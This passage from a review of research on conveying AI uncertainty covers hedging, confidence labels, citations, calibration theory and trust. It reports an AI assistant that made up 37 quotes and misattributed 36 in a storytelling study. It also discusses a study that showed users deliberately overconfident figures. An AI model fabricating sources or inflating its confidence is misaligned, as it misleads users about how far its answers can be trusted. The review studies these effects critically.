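The AI's original messages often just repeated the instruction. With these messages, participants accepted 78% of the wrong placements and couldn't tell them from right ones. The researchers then added a precise description of the chosen piece to the messages, and included a hedge when they knew the placement was wrong. Participants now accepted 36% of the wrong placements and 74% of the right ones. Part of the improvement came from the description, which let people notice mistakes.

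No deployed model's uncertainty perfectly predicts its errors. When the researchers based the hedges on the model's own uncertainty, they could do more harm than good, because people deferred to them even though the uncertainty was hardly better than chance at identifying wrong placements (AUROC of about 0.55). In tests of GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, the models' uncertainty rose when instructions were vague, as it should. But when several pieces looked alike, the error rate rose from 19% to 50% and the models' uncertainty barely changed. Hedges based on it would therefore miss many of the mistakes people would most like to catch.

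Asking a question might be better than hedging with "I'm not sure", because the answer can settle what the AI is unsure about, such as which pink piece the person means. The models rarely asked. With images of the puzzle, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5% of turns and GPT-5 on 16.7%.

The puzzle experiment and the one by Steyvers and colleagues seem to conflict about whether a model's own uncertainty is a good basis for hedging, probably because that uncertainty was informative for trivia and exam questions but not for puzzle pieces. A developer would have to test it on the specific task before using it to choose the wording.

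### Labels, percentages and source icons

The experiment by Warren and colleagues with 5,151 people compared more kinds of indicator than the other studies did, though it measured only opinions. Each participant saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer, which was right for some and wrong for others. It came with one of the following:

- a label for high or low confidence
- the same label in a more prominent bubble
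- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons for sources
- icons for sources, with wording such as "Plant experts agree on this approach"
- no indicator

Participants were poor at spotting errors. Across all three topics, they rated right answers 3.78 out of 5 for accuracy and wrong ones 3.63. The wrong medical answer recommended starting labetalol, a blood-pressure drug, at 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg. Among participants who saw a confidence indicator, answers marked as high confidence scored 3.77 and those marked as low confidence scored 3.62, so the label affected ratings about as much as correctness did. A "high confidence" label on a wrong answer would therefore roughly cancel out whatever doubts participants had.

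The type of indicator mattered even less. Participants gave plain labels the highest trust ratings and percentages the lowest, although most of the eight people the team interviewed had said they preferred percentages. Participants felt best informed by source icons with wording that expressed confidence or doubt, but these scored only 0.16 points higher than the bubble on a five-point scale.

The indicators stopped affecting participants' ratings once participants learned whether the answer was right. This is weak evidence against the indicators, because someone who knows whether an answer is right no longer needs an estimate. The ratings from before that point are more relevant to ordinary use, where nobody tells users soon afterward whether an answer was right. The effects on those ratings were also small, perhaps because participants had no decision to make and nothing to lose.

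The experiment also couldn't test how useful sources are for checking an answer. Participants couldn't open the sources because the icons were part of a static picture, so the ratings only measure how people react to seeing that an answer has sources.

### Sources as cues and as evidence

Citations can make people trust an answer more even if they don't read the sources. *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering* (Sohn, Hong and Park, 2025) cites research in which people trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were irrelevant. It also cites an estimate that about a quarter of ChatGPT's citations don't support the answer. If that is still roughly true, the presence of citations is a weak sign that an answer is reliable.

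Checking the sources helps more. According to Warren and colleagues, a 2025 experiment by Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues found that providing sources made people more confident in their own answers. People who checked the sources also got better at judging when to rely on the AI. Checking didn't eliminate over-reliance, and it takes effort. One of Warren and colleagues' interviewees said she probably wouldn't bother if she was in a rush. Others had followed links to websites that didn't exist. They wanted the relevant excerpt next to the claim so they could compare the two without reading a whole page.

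Sohn and colleagues tested whether hedging an answer would prompt people to check its source. Participants answered trivia questions using a chatbot. Each chatbot answer came with a relevant or an irrelevant source, and some answers included the words "I'm not sure". Participants opened the source 70% of the time when the answer was hedged and 30% when it wasn't. After opening the source, they accepted 58% of the answers with a relevant source and 16% of those with an irrelevant one.

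These differences are large, but the study was a pilot with six participants and no significance tests. Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. Taken at face value, they imply that when participants didn't open the source, they accepted nearly every answer whose source was irrelevant but only about 62% of those whose source was relevant. Participants presumably couldn't tell relevant sources from irrelevant ones without opening them.

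The pilot's measure of success is also a problem, because half of the chatbot's answers were correct whether or not the source was relevant. Someone who rejected every answer with an irrelevant source would have rejected as many right answers as wrong ones. The pilot therefore suggests that people respond to what they find in a source, but not that opening it made them more accurate. In real use, answers with irrelevant sources are probably wrong more often, so rejecting them would be more helpful.

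### A design for intelligence analysts

People who summarise documents for a living might accept a more elaborate display than Wilson would. In *Addressing Uncertainty in LLM Outputs for Trust Calibration*, Armstrong, Anderson and colleagues (2025) designed one for intelligence analysts, who may have to decide how far to rely on a model's summary. They developed and evaluated eight visual conventions for marking uncertainty in summaries, and combined them in a proposed tool called the Multiple Agent Validation System. The tool has ten features, and three virtual agents help the analyst examine the language. They made four prototypes, one an interactive simulation and the other three narrative videos about how analysts would use the tool.

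The design is useful as a catalogue of options, and Armstrong and colleagues consider how it might apply to medicine and climate forecasting. But their abstract mentions no test of whether analysts who use the tool trust summaries more appropriately or make better decisions. The three extra agents would also give analysts more output to judge, and they might make some of the same errors as the model that wrote the summary.

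Designers still have no agreed guidelines for communicating uncertainty, according to *CURE2026*, a workshop summary by Gajcin, Jeromela and colleagues (2026).

### Does a display replace checking or direct it?

A display might make users feel that someone has already done the checking. The best evidence for this comes from the medical experiment, where people who saw the diagram of steps opened fewer links and made fewer searches.

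However, the searches they skipped were mostly ones they didn't need. Villavicencio and colleagues report that this group searched the web on 15.7% of questions when the AI was right and 33.9% when it was wrong. People with no display searched on 34.2% of questions overall, with no significant difference between right and wrong answers. So the diagram hardly reduced searching where the AI was wrong, and roughly halved it where the AI was right. (These figures, unlike those for links, do fit the group's overall average.)

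That is close to what a good display should do, but it didn't lead to better answers. Participants who saw the diagram still accepted 51.9% of the wrong answers, almost exactly the same share as people with no display. The questions may have been too hard to settle with a quick search. One participant who described checking carefully and felt very confident got half of the answers right.

*Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling* (2026) gives stronger evidence that a display can direct attention. Xu, Zhao and colleagues asked 26 professionals, including journalists, filmmakers and game designers, to develop stories about climate change with an AI that quoted from a collection of 162 documents. In one version of the tool, a program looked up each quote in its source and underlined it in green if it matched well, yellow if it matched partly and red if it hardly matched.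 Clicking a quote opened the document at the right place.

Among the 18 people who pointed at both weakly matched and well-matched quotes, the weakly matched ones got an average of 3.2 looks each and the well-matched ones 0.9. The warnings were mostly correct. Of 1,340 quotes, the program marked 84 as partial or weak matches, and the researchers confirmed that 79 of those were faulty. The AI had made up 37 of the faulty quotes and attributed another 36 to the wrong source. The researchers didn't review the green quotes, so they don't know how many errors the program missed.

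Xu and colleagues also report that people pointed at citations six times as often with the new version, but this overstates the change. About 95% of the time, they were pointing at the coloured underlines, which the ordinary version didn't have. They pointed at the numbered citation badges, which both versions had, about 1.2 times per person with the new version, compared with about 3.5 with the ordinary one. People opened source documents slightly more often with the new version (2.6 times against 1.8), but the difference wasn't significant. Only visits of under 30 seconds clearly increased.

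A brief look at the source document may be enough to check a quote if the document opens at the right sentence. The experiment can't confirm this, because the new version added the colours, the clickable quotes and a 3D map of the documents together. Xu and colleagues also don't report whether participants kept the faulty quotes out of their stories. Trust in the tool rose from 4.6 to 5.1 out of 7. The increase could be justified, since most of the quotes matched their sources, or it could be a reaction to seeing so much green on the screen.

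The underlines had two advantages over the medical displays. They showed the result of a comparison with a document instead of the model's rating of its own answer, and they let readers open the evidence with one click. But they covered much less, because a green underline means only that the quote is in the source. The source may be wrong, or the AI may have drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

People are probably most likely to rely on a display instead of checking when it looks like the result of a check but contains only the model's own estimates, such as a neat diagram of arguments with a percentage on each. Designers can reduce this risk by linking the doubtful claim directly to the evidence. In Wilson's case, a mark on "eight years" that opened the health department's page at the five-year rule would let her correct the answer in a few seconds, even if she ignored every percentage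 on the screen.

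## Why an accurate confidence figure may not improve decisions

A calibrated confidence figure is enough for a good decision if the user has nothing to add to it. Suppose a chatbot puts the chance that Wilson's symptom needs a doctor at 30%, its figures are calibrated, and she knows nothing relevant that she hasn't typed in. She only has to decide how high the chance must be before a visit is worthwhile. If missing a real problem would be four times as bad as a needless visit, her cut-off is:

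cost of needless visit ÷ (cost of needless visit + cost of missed problem) = 1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 20%

She should go, since 30% is above 20%. No other rule that uses only the figure does better on average.

Even here, better calibration may change very little. If developers corrected the model's figure from 60% to 45%, Wilson would still see a doctor. A correction changes her decision only when the old and new figures fall on opposite sides of her cut-off.

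People often have information the model lacks, which is a major reason to leave decisions to them. They have to combine the model's confidence figure with their own judgement, and calibration doesn't guarantee that they can do this well.

### When the user has information of her own

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, analysed a person who makes a yes/no decision, such as whether to treat a patient. They assumed that:

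- The model reports B, its probability that acting is right, and B is perfectly calibrated.
- The person forms her own confidence, H, before she sees B. She may have information that the model lacks. H has only a few levels, such as low and high.
- Acting is right at least as often when H is higher.
- She never becomes less willing to act because H or B rises. If she would treat a patient when both are 70%, she would also treat at 80%.

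They call a person who meets the last condition rational, and her decision rule *monotone*. They proved that in infinitely many situations all four assumptions hold and yet every monotone rule π does worse than the best possible rule π*:

average utility of π < average utility of π*

In a constructed example, a doctor has to decide whether to start an antibiotic before the lab results arrive. Her confidence that it will help is either low or high, and the model's is either 40% or 60%. The four combinations are equally common, and the table shows how often the antibiotic helps in each.

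| Doctor's confidence | Model's figure is 40% | Model's figure is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 75% |
| High | 70% | 45% |

The model is calibrated, because the averages of the two columns are 40% and 60%. The doctor's confidence is informative too, since the antibiotic helps 42.5% of the time when that confidence is low and 57.5% when it is high. But when the model's confidence and the doctor's are both high, the antibiotic helps less than half the time. This might happen if patients who look ill and also have abnormal blood tests often have a chronic disease instead of an infection.

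The best rule is to treat when exactly one of the two confidence levels, the doctor's or the model's, is high. It gives the right decision 72.5% of the time, the average of 90%, 70%, 75% and 55%. But few doctors would think of a rule that requires them to treat a patient they are confident about when the model's figure is 40%, and not to treat the same patient when the figure is 60%. The best monotone rule, meaning one in which higher confidence never counts against treatment, is to treat unless both levels are low. It is right 70% of the time.

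The loss in this example is small, and even the monotone rule is much better than following the model alone (60%) or the doctor alone (57.5%). The theorem proves that such situations exist, not that they are common. It also uses "rational" in a narrow sense, for people who assume that more confidence is always a stronger reason to act, as most users probably do. The imaginary decision-maker in the benchmark by Guo and colleagues would instead know the table and follow it, so she would reach 72.5%.

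Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez proved that the problem can arise even if the model's figure is the exact probability given all the model's inputs. This happens because calibration averages over the person's levels of confidence. In the example, the model's 60% is correct on average, but the true figure is 75% when the doctor is doubtful and 45% when she is confident.

### Fitting the figure to the user's own confidence

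Their remedy is to *align* the model's confidence with the person's. Under perfect alignment, the chance that acting is right never falls as the two confidences rise:

P(Y = 1 | H = h, B = b) ≤ P(Y = 1 | H = h′, B = b′) whenever h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′

Y = 1 means acting is right. The antibiotic example violates this condition, most severely where the chance falls from 75% to 45% as the doctor's confidence rises.

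If alignment is perfect, at least one monotone rule is optimal, and if violations are small, at least one is nearly optimal. With one point per correct decision, the best monotone rule falls short of the optimal rule by at most 2.5 times the largest violation. This limit is loose, since in the example it allows a loss of 75 percentage points and the actual loss is 2.5 points.

Developers can achieve alignment through *multicalibration*, which here means calibrating the model separately for each level of the user's confidence. They group past cases by the user's confidence, then divide each group into bins by the model's confidence figure. The system then replaces the model's figure with the share of cases in that bin in which acting was right.

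In the example, the system would ask for the doctor's confidence and display the matching entry from the table. A figure of 60% would become 75% if she was doubtful and 45% if she was confident. If she treated whenever the new figure was above 50%, she would be right 72.5% of the time.

The new figure already takes her opinion into account, though. If she saw 75% and lowered it because she had doubts, she would count them twice. The method also requires users to state their confidence before every answer, and developers need enough past cases at each confidence level. A hospital might manage this, but most people would find it tiresome with a chatbot.

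In the same paper, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez reanalysed 15,063 predictions by 471 people in the US. The tasks were dating paintings, recognising cities, spotting sarcasm and guessing incomes. The higher the AI's confidence figure, the more people's own confidence rose, whatever it had been at first. This supports the assumption that people follow monotone rules.

The evidence that alignment improved people's decisions is weaker. People with advice were better than the AI at telling the possible answers apart, as measured by AUROC, only on the cities task, which had the best alignment. But on the income task, which had the worst, they almost matched the AI, at 79.9% against 80.0%. On the paintings task, alignment was much better but they fell further short, at 82.0% against 86.7%. The tasks also differed in many other ways, and Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez asked readers to treat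 their conclusions with caution until someone had varied alignment within a single task.

### A card game that varied alignment

In a later experiment, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, recruited 703 people to play a card game. In each of 24 rounds, players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 red and black ones, guessed the colour of a card drawn at random from the whole pile, and stated their confidence. They then saw the AI's probability that the card was red and could change their answer. Players earned 12 pence for each point they had at the end.

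The AI's probabilities were calibrated by design. To vary alignment, the researchers changed which cards players saw. Some players saw a fair sample of the pile. Others saw a sample that exaggerated the difference between the pile and the AI's figure, or one that was skewed toward the AI's figure. For example, if the pile had more red cards than the AI's figure implied, players with samples skewed toward the figure tended to see too few red cards.

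A fourth group saw samples skewed toward the AI's original figure, but the system displayed figures realigned using data from 302 of the participants. Each group had about 100 people.

| Cards shown | Largest alignment error | Calibration error (ECE) |
|---|---|---|
| Fair sample | 0.06 | 0.055 |
| Skewed away from the AI's figure | 0.10 | 0.090 |
| Skewed toward the AI's figure | 0.20 | 0.036 |
| Skewed toward it, with realigned figures | 0.12 | 0.033 |

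The group with the worst alignment had a lower calibration error than either of the better-aligned groups that saw the original figures, so a developer who checked only calibration would have missed the problem.

The researchers counted a guess as right if it matched the majority colour of the pile. After a wrong first guess, players in the two better-aligned groups ended up with the right colour at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the worst-aligned group. This appears to support alignment strongly, but some of the difference may come from another effect of skewing the cards. Players whose cards were skewed toward the AI's figure disagreed with the AI less often, so the AI had fewer chances to correct them.

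The realigned group is a cleaner test because its players saw the same kind of samples as the worst-aligned group, and only the AI's confidence figures differed. Realignment raised the share of correct final guesses by about 2 percentage points, whether the first guess was correct or wrong. The evidence for this increase was strong after correct first guesses but weak after wrong ones. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect finer realignment with more data to have a larger effect, which is plausible but untested.

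They also calculated the best score any monotone rule could have achieved in each group. It barely differed between groups, whereas players' actual scores differed more, so the limit in the 2023 theorem can't explain much of the difference in actual scores. Alignment may matter more because it makes a good rule easier to find.

### Learning when to follow the figure

Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, studied how quickly a decision-maker could find the best rule by trial and error. They measured *regret*, the total utility she loses compared with following the best rule from the start. Suppose she makes T decisions, her own confidence has |H| levels and the AI's figure has |B| possible values. Whatever learning method she uses, in some situations her expected regret grows at least as fast as:

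√(|H| × |B| × T)

If the AI is perfectly aligned with her, a simple method keeps the growth to:

√(|H| × T × log T)

Without alignment, if a person has four levels of confidence and the AI can show 100 different percentages, she may have to learn what each of 400 combinations means. With alignment, she needs only four cut-offs, one for each level of her own confidence, however many figures the AI can show. Over 1,000 decisions, alignment makes the expression about four times smaller, but such formulas leave out constants, so the real saving could be quite different.

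The learner in these results is an algorithm. On data from the card game and an earlier study, an algorithm that assumed perfect alignment had lower regret than one that didn't, even when alignment was imperfect, as long as a weaker form of alignment held. These results don't show whether people learn in a similar way.

The result also assumes that the decision-maker always finds out which choice was right. Wilson often doesn't find out, whereas a doctor who starts an antibiotic and later receives the lab culture usually does.

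### Rules for combining two opinions

An organisation could avoid relying on users' judgement by fixing a rule in advance, such as averaging the person's and the AI's figures or following whichever is more confident. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that almost no such rule is safe, even if the person and the AI are both calibrated.

A rule is *reliable* if it is never less accurate than the worse of the two parties, which is a low standard. Every reliable rule provably always follows the same party, except possibly when the other party is completely certain (0% or 100%).

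In another hypothetical example, a person and an AI each estimate the chance of "yes" in 100 yes/no cases, and every estimate is either 80% or 40%.

| Person | AI | Cases | Cases where "yes" is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 40 | 40 |
| 80% | 40% | 10 | 0 |
| 40% | 80% | 10 | 0 |
| 40% | 40% | 40 | 20 |

Suppose a person and an AI judge the same 100 yes-or-no cases, and both give calibrated probabilities that the answer is "yes". Each gives 80% in 50 cases, of which 40 are "yes", and 40% in the other 50, of which 20 are "yes". Alone, each gets 70 cases right. They disagree in 20 cases, and the correct answer in all 20 is "no". Averaging their figures in those cases gives 60%, which leads to "yes", so the total correct falls to 60. Following the more confident party has the same result.

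Answering "yes" only when both favour it would get 80 cases right. But you can't tell this just from knowing that both are calibrated, and the same rule could fail in a different set of cases. You would also need to know how often each party is right when the two disagree. Even a calibrated confidence of 95% may be far too high in those cases.

The theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't show that averaging usually fails. Peng and colleagues also describe when collaboration can work. One party can make the decisions while the other overrides only errors it is certain about. Combining predictions also works if the parties' errors are independent, but people and AI systems may find the same cases hard. The remaining option is to learn from records of both parties' predictions and the outcomes.

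Nalisnick and colleagues examined systems that do this. One combines the model's probability with a record of the person's past mistakes. Suppose the model gives "yes" a 60% chance and the person answers "no". In past cases, she answered "no" 20% of the time when the truth was "yes" and 70% of the time when it was "no". The combined chance of "yes" is:

(0.6 × 0.2) ÷ (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.7) = 30%

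This calculation assumes that, for a given right answer, the person's errors are unrelated to the model's. If the same blurred photograph misleads both, the system counts one piece of evidence twice. Nalisnick and colleagues proved that as the model approaches the best possible predictor, the assumption fails and the combined figure becomes increasingly miscalibrated.

They also examined a simpler approach, which trains another model to combine the two opinions. Neither approach preserves the calibration of the person's own judgement. That model, for example, receives the person's answer but not their confidence in it.

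A system can also delegate each case to either the person or the model. Content moderation often works like this, with a model removing obvious violations and people deciding the ambiguous cases. To route cases well, the system has to estimate whether the person or the model would decide each case better, and the more expert the person is, the more precise these estimates have to be. If the person's advantage comes from information the system can't observe, the system can't identify all the cases she should handle. For the antibiotic decision, the system might have the blood test but no information about how the patient looks, so it would have trouble identifying the patients whose appearance should change the decision.

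### Does calibrating a model change what people do?

These results concern ideal decision-makers. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, tested the effect of calibration on ordinary people.

In one experiment, 150 people saw the forecast chance of rain for each of 20 days. They rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity, and then learned whether it had rained. In the other, 175 people acted as loan officers. They rated how likely they were to approve each of 20 loans, saw the model's estimate of the chance of repayment and could revise their rating. They then learned whether the borrower had repaid, and gained or lost up to 10 cents per loan.

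Calibration reduced the model's expected calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain predictions and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loan predictions. Its accuracy stayed at about 80%. But people who saw the calibrated confidence figures didn't report significantly more trust than those who saw the uncalibrated ones, and their ratings followed the figures about as closely.

This isn't very surprising, because the calibration method adjusts figures without reversing their order. Someone who cancels on days with high figures will mostly cancel on the same days as before. Participants also had little chance to notice the improvement. If it rained on eight of ten days marked 90%, few people would suspect the forecast was inaccurate.

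Nizri and colleagues then tried a correction based on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people make risky choices. In this theory, people give a stated probability p the weight:

w(p) = p^γ ÷ (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

With γ = 0.71, a value from a survey of people in the US, people weigh a stated 90% as about 79% and a stated 10% as about 17%. The correction reverses this by raising high figures and lowering low ones, so a true chance of about 80% appears as roughly 90%.

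When the researchers added this correction to the calibrated model, people's ratings correlated significantly more strongly with the model's figures. Their trust again didn't differ significantly. But a higher correlation doesn't mean better decisions. The correction spreads the figures out, which can raise a correlation even if people are no better at using them. In another version with similar figures but random outcomes, the correlation was lower. This suggests that people paid attention to the model's record, but it doesn't rule out an effect of the wider spread.

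The finding that calibration makes little difference has some support elsewhere. Nalisnick and colleagues cite work by Cao and colleagues in which people benefited from seeing confidence scores whether or not the scores were calibrated.

### Deliberately overconfident advice

If people underuse good advice, making it look more confident might improve their decisions. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) tested this on the same four kinds of task as the 2023 reanalysis. The "AI" advice was the average answer of earlier participants and was roughly calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.074.

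They first collected responses from 246 people, who changed their answer or their confidence about half the time they received advice. They used these data to model when people respond to advice and how far they move. They then searched for the change to the displayed confidence that would most improve people's final answers in that model. The change they found made the advice more confident throughout, with a high minimum, and left the recommended answers unchanged.

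In the main experiment, the researchers recruited 50 people in the US for each task and randomly assigned them the original or the overconfident advice. The overconfident advice improved accuracy more on nearly all the tasks. In a repeat with people in the UK, it raised final accuracy by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 for cities. The improvement across both countries was statistically significant (p = 0.009).

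However, the advice was better than people's unaided answers on every task, so almost anything that persuaded people to follow it more often would have helped. For paintings, it was right 90% of the time, compared with 64% for people alone. In simulations, the benefit of overconfidence fell from 3.1 percentage points to 0.7 as the accuracy of the advice fell from 85% to 75%. Overconfidence also makes wrong answers more persuasive, so it would probably do harm if the AI were less accurate than the user, or if following bad advice were much worse than ignoring good advice.

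Stanford HAI's *Worse AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance*, a public summary of the study, quotes Zou as saying that uncalibrated, confident-seeming AI "ends up being more beneficial for the human user". Vodrahalli and colleagues were more cautious in the paper, writing that their methods were not yet suitable for practical use.

### Is it deceptive, and would it last?

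The obvious objection is that showing users 90% when the evidence supports 75% deceives them. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their AI can mislead people, and say their aim was to show why designers should model human behaviour. They also suggest that altering the displayed confidence could work as a nudge, helping people absorb a number whose importance they would otherwise miss.

The nudge defence is weak when users need the probability itself. Suppose the true chance that Wilson's symptom needs a doctor is 25%, but the chatbot displays 10% to make its reassurance more convincing. She stays home because 10% is below her cut-off of 20%. She will be right three times out of four, but she has taken a risk she would have refused had she known the real figure. A distortion that raises the share of correct answers can therefore lead to worse decisions when some mistakes do more harm than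 others.

The correction by Nizri and colleagues is easier to defend, because it is meant to get people to give the figure its proper weight. If everyone treated a stated 90% as 80%, displaying 90% for a true 80% would in effect communicate 80%. But people differ, and anyone who takes percentages literally would be misled. The weight someone gives a probability when choosing may also differ from what she believes the probability to be.

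Distorted figures may also stop working once people notice the distortion. When Vodrahalli and colleagues collected their data, participants didn't learn which answers were right, and the researchers assumed that people's behaviour stayed the same over time. In everyday use, someone who acted on 20 answers marked 95% would expect about one mistake. If only 80% of such answers were right, she would find about four, and might start to discount every figure. Developers could then inflate the figures further, but new users would see these figures before learning to discount them.

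The rain and loan experiments are slightly reassuring, because participants saw the outcome after each case and their trust didn't change significantly between the first case and the last. But 20 cases is a short trial, and someone who uses a system every day would have far more chances to notice.

Human-aligned calibration avoids much of this problem because the adjusted figure is still accurate for the user who sees it. If the doctor kept a record of the cases where she had doubts and the system displayed 75%, she would find that the antibiotic helped in about three-quarters of them. The adjustment would still work if designers explained it to her.

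## How experience, speed and fluency change trust

People who use an AI regularly find out that some of its answers were right and others wrong, and they adjust their trust. They also judge it by things that may have little to do with accuracy, such as how quickly it responds.

### Learning from observed errors

Suppose a company says its chatbot is right 90% of the time. A new user gives this claim as much weight as ten answers she has checked herself, nine of them right. She then checks ten real answers and finds four mistakes. Her estimate of the chatbot's accuracy falls to:

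(9 + 6) ÷ (10 + 10) = 75%

If she had given the claim as much weight as 100 checked answers, her estimate would have fallen only to 87%. But she has reason to give it less weight, because the company may have tested the chatbot on easier questions than hers and benefits from a high figure. Also, if the chatbot answered 90% of her kind of questions correctly, the chance of four or more mistakes in ten would be only about 1%.

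A few observations can also mislead. If many people each check ten answers from a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, about 35% of them will see no mistakes and 26% will see at least two. The first group may trust it too much and the second too little.

People may also react to mistakes more strongly than this calculation suggests. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) cites research on "algorithm aversion", in which people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. It also cites work in which the order of an AI's mistakes affected how much people over-relied on it.

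According to Behzad and colleagues, two earlier experiments found that people trust a model more when they see a high accuracy figure (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019; Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022). The second also studied the model's confidence, which affected how accurate people thought the model was. Ventura and colleagues add that in controlled studies, the accuracy people observe often affects their trust and reliance more than stated accuracy or confidence.

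This kind of learning depends on finding out which answers were right. Wilson rarely finds out, so a stated figure may be the best evidence she has about a health chatbot.

### Overall accuracy and accuracy on similar cases

Behzad and colleagues compared several ways of describing an AI's performance. They asked 272 people in the US to judge whether individuals in California earned more than $80,000 a year. After ten practice cases, participants judged 40 more for a bonus, and learned after each case whether they had been right. One group worked without AI. The other four saw an AI's prediction in one of these forms:

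- the prediction alone
- the prediction, after an introduction that said the AI was 80% accurate
- the prediction with the AI's confidence in it
- the prediction with the AI's overall accuracy and its accuracy for similar individuals

To get the last figure, the researchers trained a decision tree to predict where the AI would go wrong. The tree sorted people into groups with similar characteristics, and the display showed the AI's past accuracy for the matching group, such as 82.5%.

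The AI was right on 32 of the 40 cases. The researchers chose the eight wrong predictions so that the confidence and similar-case figures were misleadingly high for four and suitably low for the other four. The table shows average scores and how often a typical participant would follow each kind of prediction. These rates are estimates from the study's statistical models for a 37-year-old who got eight practice cases right.

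| | Prediction alone | Overall accuracy | Confidence | Similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed right predictions | 93% | 95% | 97% | 97% |
| Followed wrong predictions with high figures | 85% | 88% | 94% | 91% |
| Followed wrong predictions with low figures | 61% | 69% | 49% | 47% |
| Average score | 79.0% | 79.6% | 82.5% | 81.5% |

People who were told that the AI was 80% accurate followed it more often overall, but they became no better at telling right predictions from wrong ones, as one would expect when the figure is the same for every prediction. The figure also added little to what they could learn for themselves, since everyone saw the right answer after each case.

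The other two figures varied from case to case, and people responded to them. They followed more of the correct predictions and fewer of the wrong predictions that had low figures, but they also followed more of the wrong predictions that had high figures.

Both of these groups scored significantly higher than people without AI, who averaged 78.0%. They also scored slightly higher than the AI alone, which scored 80%, so they achieved complementary performance. The study doesn't report whether they did significantly better than people who saw only the prediction, which would be the fairer test of the figures. The difference was about one question in 40.

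*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026), a medical article, uses a 272-person experiment to recommend that clinical systems show their performance on similar past cases. This is almost certainly the original experiment, since the number of participants and the five conditions match and the two papers share several authors. The abstract reports that stating overall accuracy didn't improve decisions, which fits the original results, but it omits the finding that ordinary confidence scores worked at least as well as similar-case figures.

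The abstract also says that similar-case figures were especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The original results suggest otherwise, because people with these figures followed confident but wrong predictions more often than people who saw the prediction alone. They did so somewhat less often than people with confidence scores, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. The participants were lay people guessing incomes, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about doctors.

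### Disclosing limitations at the start

Developers can also warn people about an AI's weaknesses before they use it. In the skin-lesion experiment by Ventura and colleagues, one group received an introduction with no example predictions. A second group saw two confident predictions, a third saw two doubtful ones, and a fourth saw one of each. A fifth group also saw one of each and was told that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the AI's prediction a lot, even though the lesion was the same.

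According to the abstract, only limitation disclosure "for case-wise measures" reliably affected calibration. The case-wise measures are the ratings participants gave after each case. Participants got the warning about limitations only once, at the start, and its effect appeared in these ratings but not in a general trust questionnaire.

Even the effect on case-by-case ratings was inconsistent. The researchers compared the ratings with six measures of the AI's performance, such as its overall accuracy and the share of melanomas it detected. After they allowed for differences between participants, the group that received the warning differed significantly from the group with no examples on three of the six measures for trust, and on four for estimated accuracy. The warned group didn't differ significantly from the group that saw the same kinds of example without the warning, so the warning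 itself may not have caused the effect.

The cases people saw seemed to matter far more than the introduction. Each participant saw one of five sets of 15 cases, and the set explained about 31% of the variation in how well their case-by-case trust was calibrated. The introduction explained about another 3%. Ventura and colleagues suggest that participants noticed differences in the quality of the predictions.

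A simpler explanation is that much of the effect came from how the researchers measured calibration, as the gap between a person's ratings and the AI's performance. If everyone gave ratings of about 70%, people whose set was 70% accurate would look well calibrated and people whose set was 50% accurate would not, even if nobody had noticed any difference. The sets explained only about 6% of the variation in the ratings themselves, which supports this explanation.

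The researchers found no evidence that calibration improved over the 15 cases. But participants never found out which predictions were right, so they had little to learn from. Their models of calibration over time also produced no usable estimates. The experiment therefore can't show whether people would improve with feedback.

### What people infer from speed and ease

Most AI systems give answers without a confidence figure, and people infer how confident the system is. Colombatto and Fleming (2026) studied how people do this in seven experiments, reported in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*. In the first, 113 people watched another agent decide which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern, and rated how confident the agent seemed from 0 to 100. The researchers presented the agent sometimes as another person and sometimes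 as a robot, but they generated its choices the same way in both cases, so the two agents performed equally well.

People rated the agent as more confident when it chose quickly and when it was right. They also rated it as more confident on easier images, but only when it chose correctly. These are sensible ways to judge humans, who tend to answer faster when they are sure.

But people gave the robot an average of 54 and the human 46, although the robot and the human behaved the same way. The difference also appeared when the researchers called the machine a "computer algorithm", and when the task was to judge which of two countries had the larger population (63 against 59). In an advice experiment, people changed their answers more often when they thought the advice came from an algorithm.

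There was no overall difference when the agents had to recognise emotions in faces. Colombatto and Fleming's explanation is that people may expect a machine to be better than a human at detecting patterns but not at reading emotions, and so assume it is more confident at the first task.

Experience corrected some of this. In the first experiment, the robot's advantage was largest at the beginning and shrank as people watched more choices.

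Speed is probably a worse guide to a chatbot's confidence than to a person's. A chatbot's response time depends partly on the length of the answer and how busy the company's computers are, and the chatbot may state a wrong dose as quickly as a right one. Colombatto and Fleming used simple choices and didn't test fluent text. But Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations make people more confident in an answer, which suggests that people also take fluency as a sign of accuracy.

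### Wrong advice and "I don't know"

Saying "I don't know" is often better than guessing. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether access to AI makes people less willing to say it. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They could always decline to answer.

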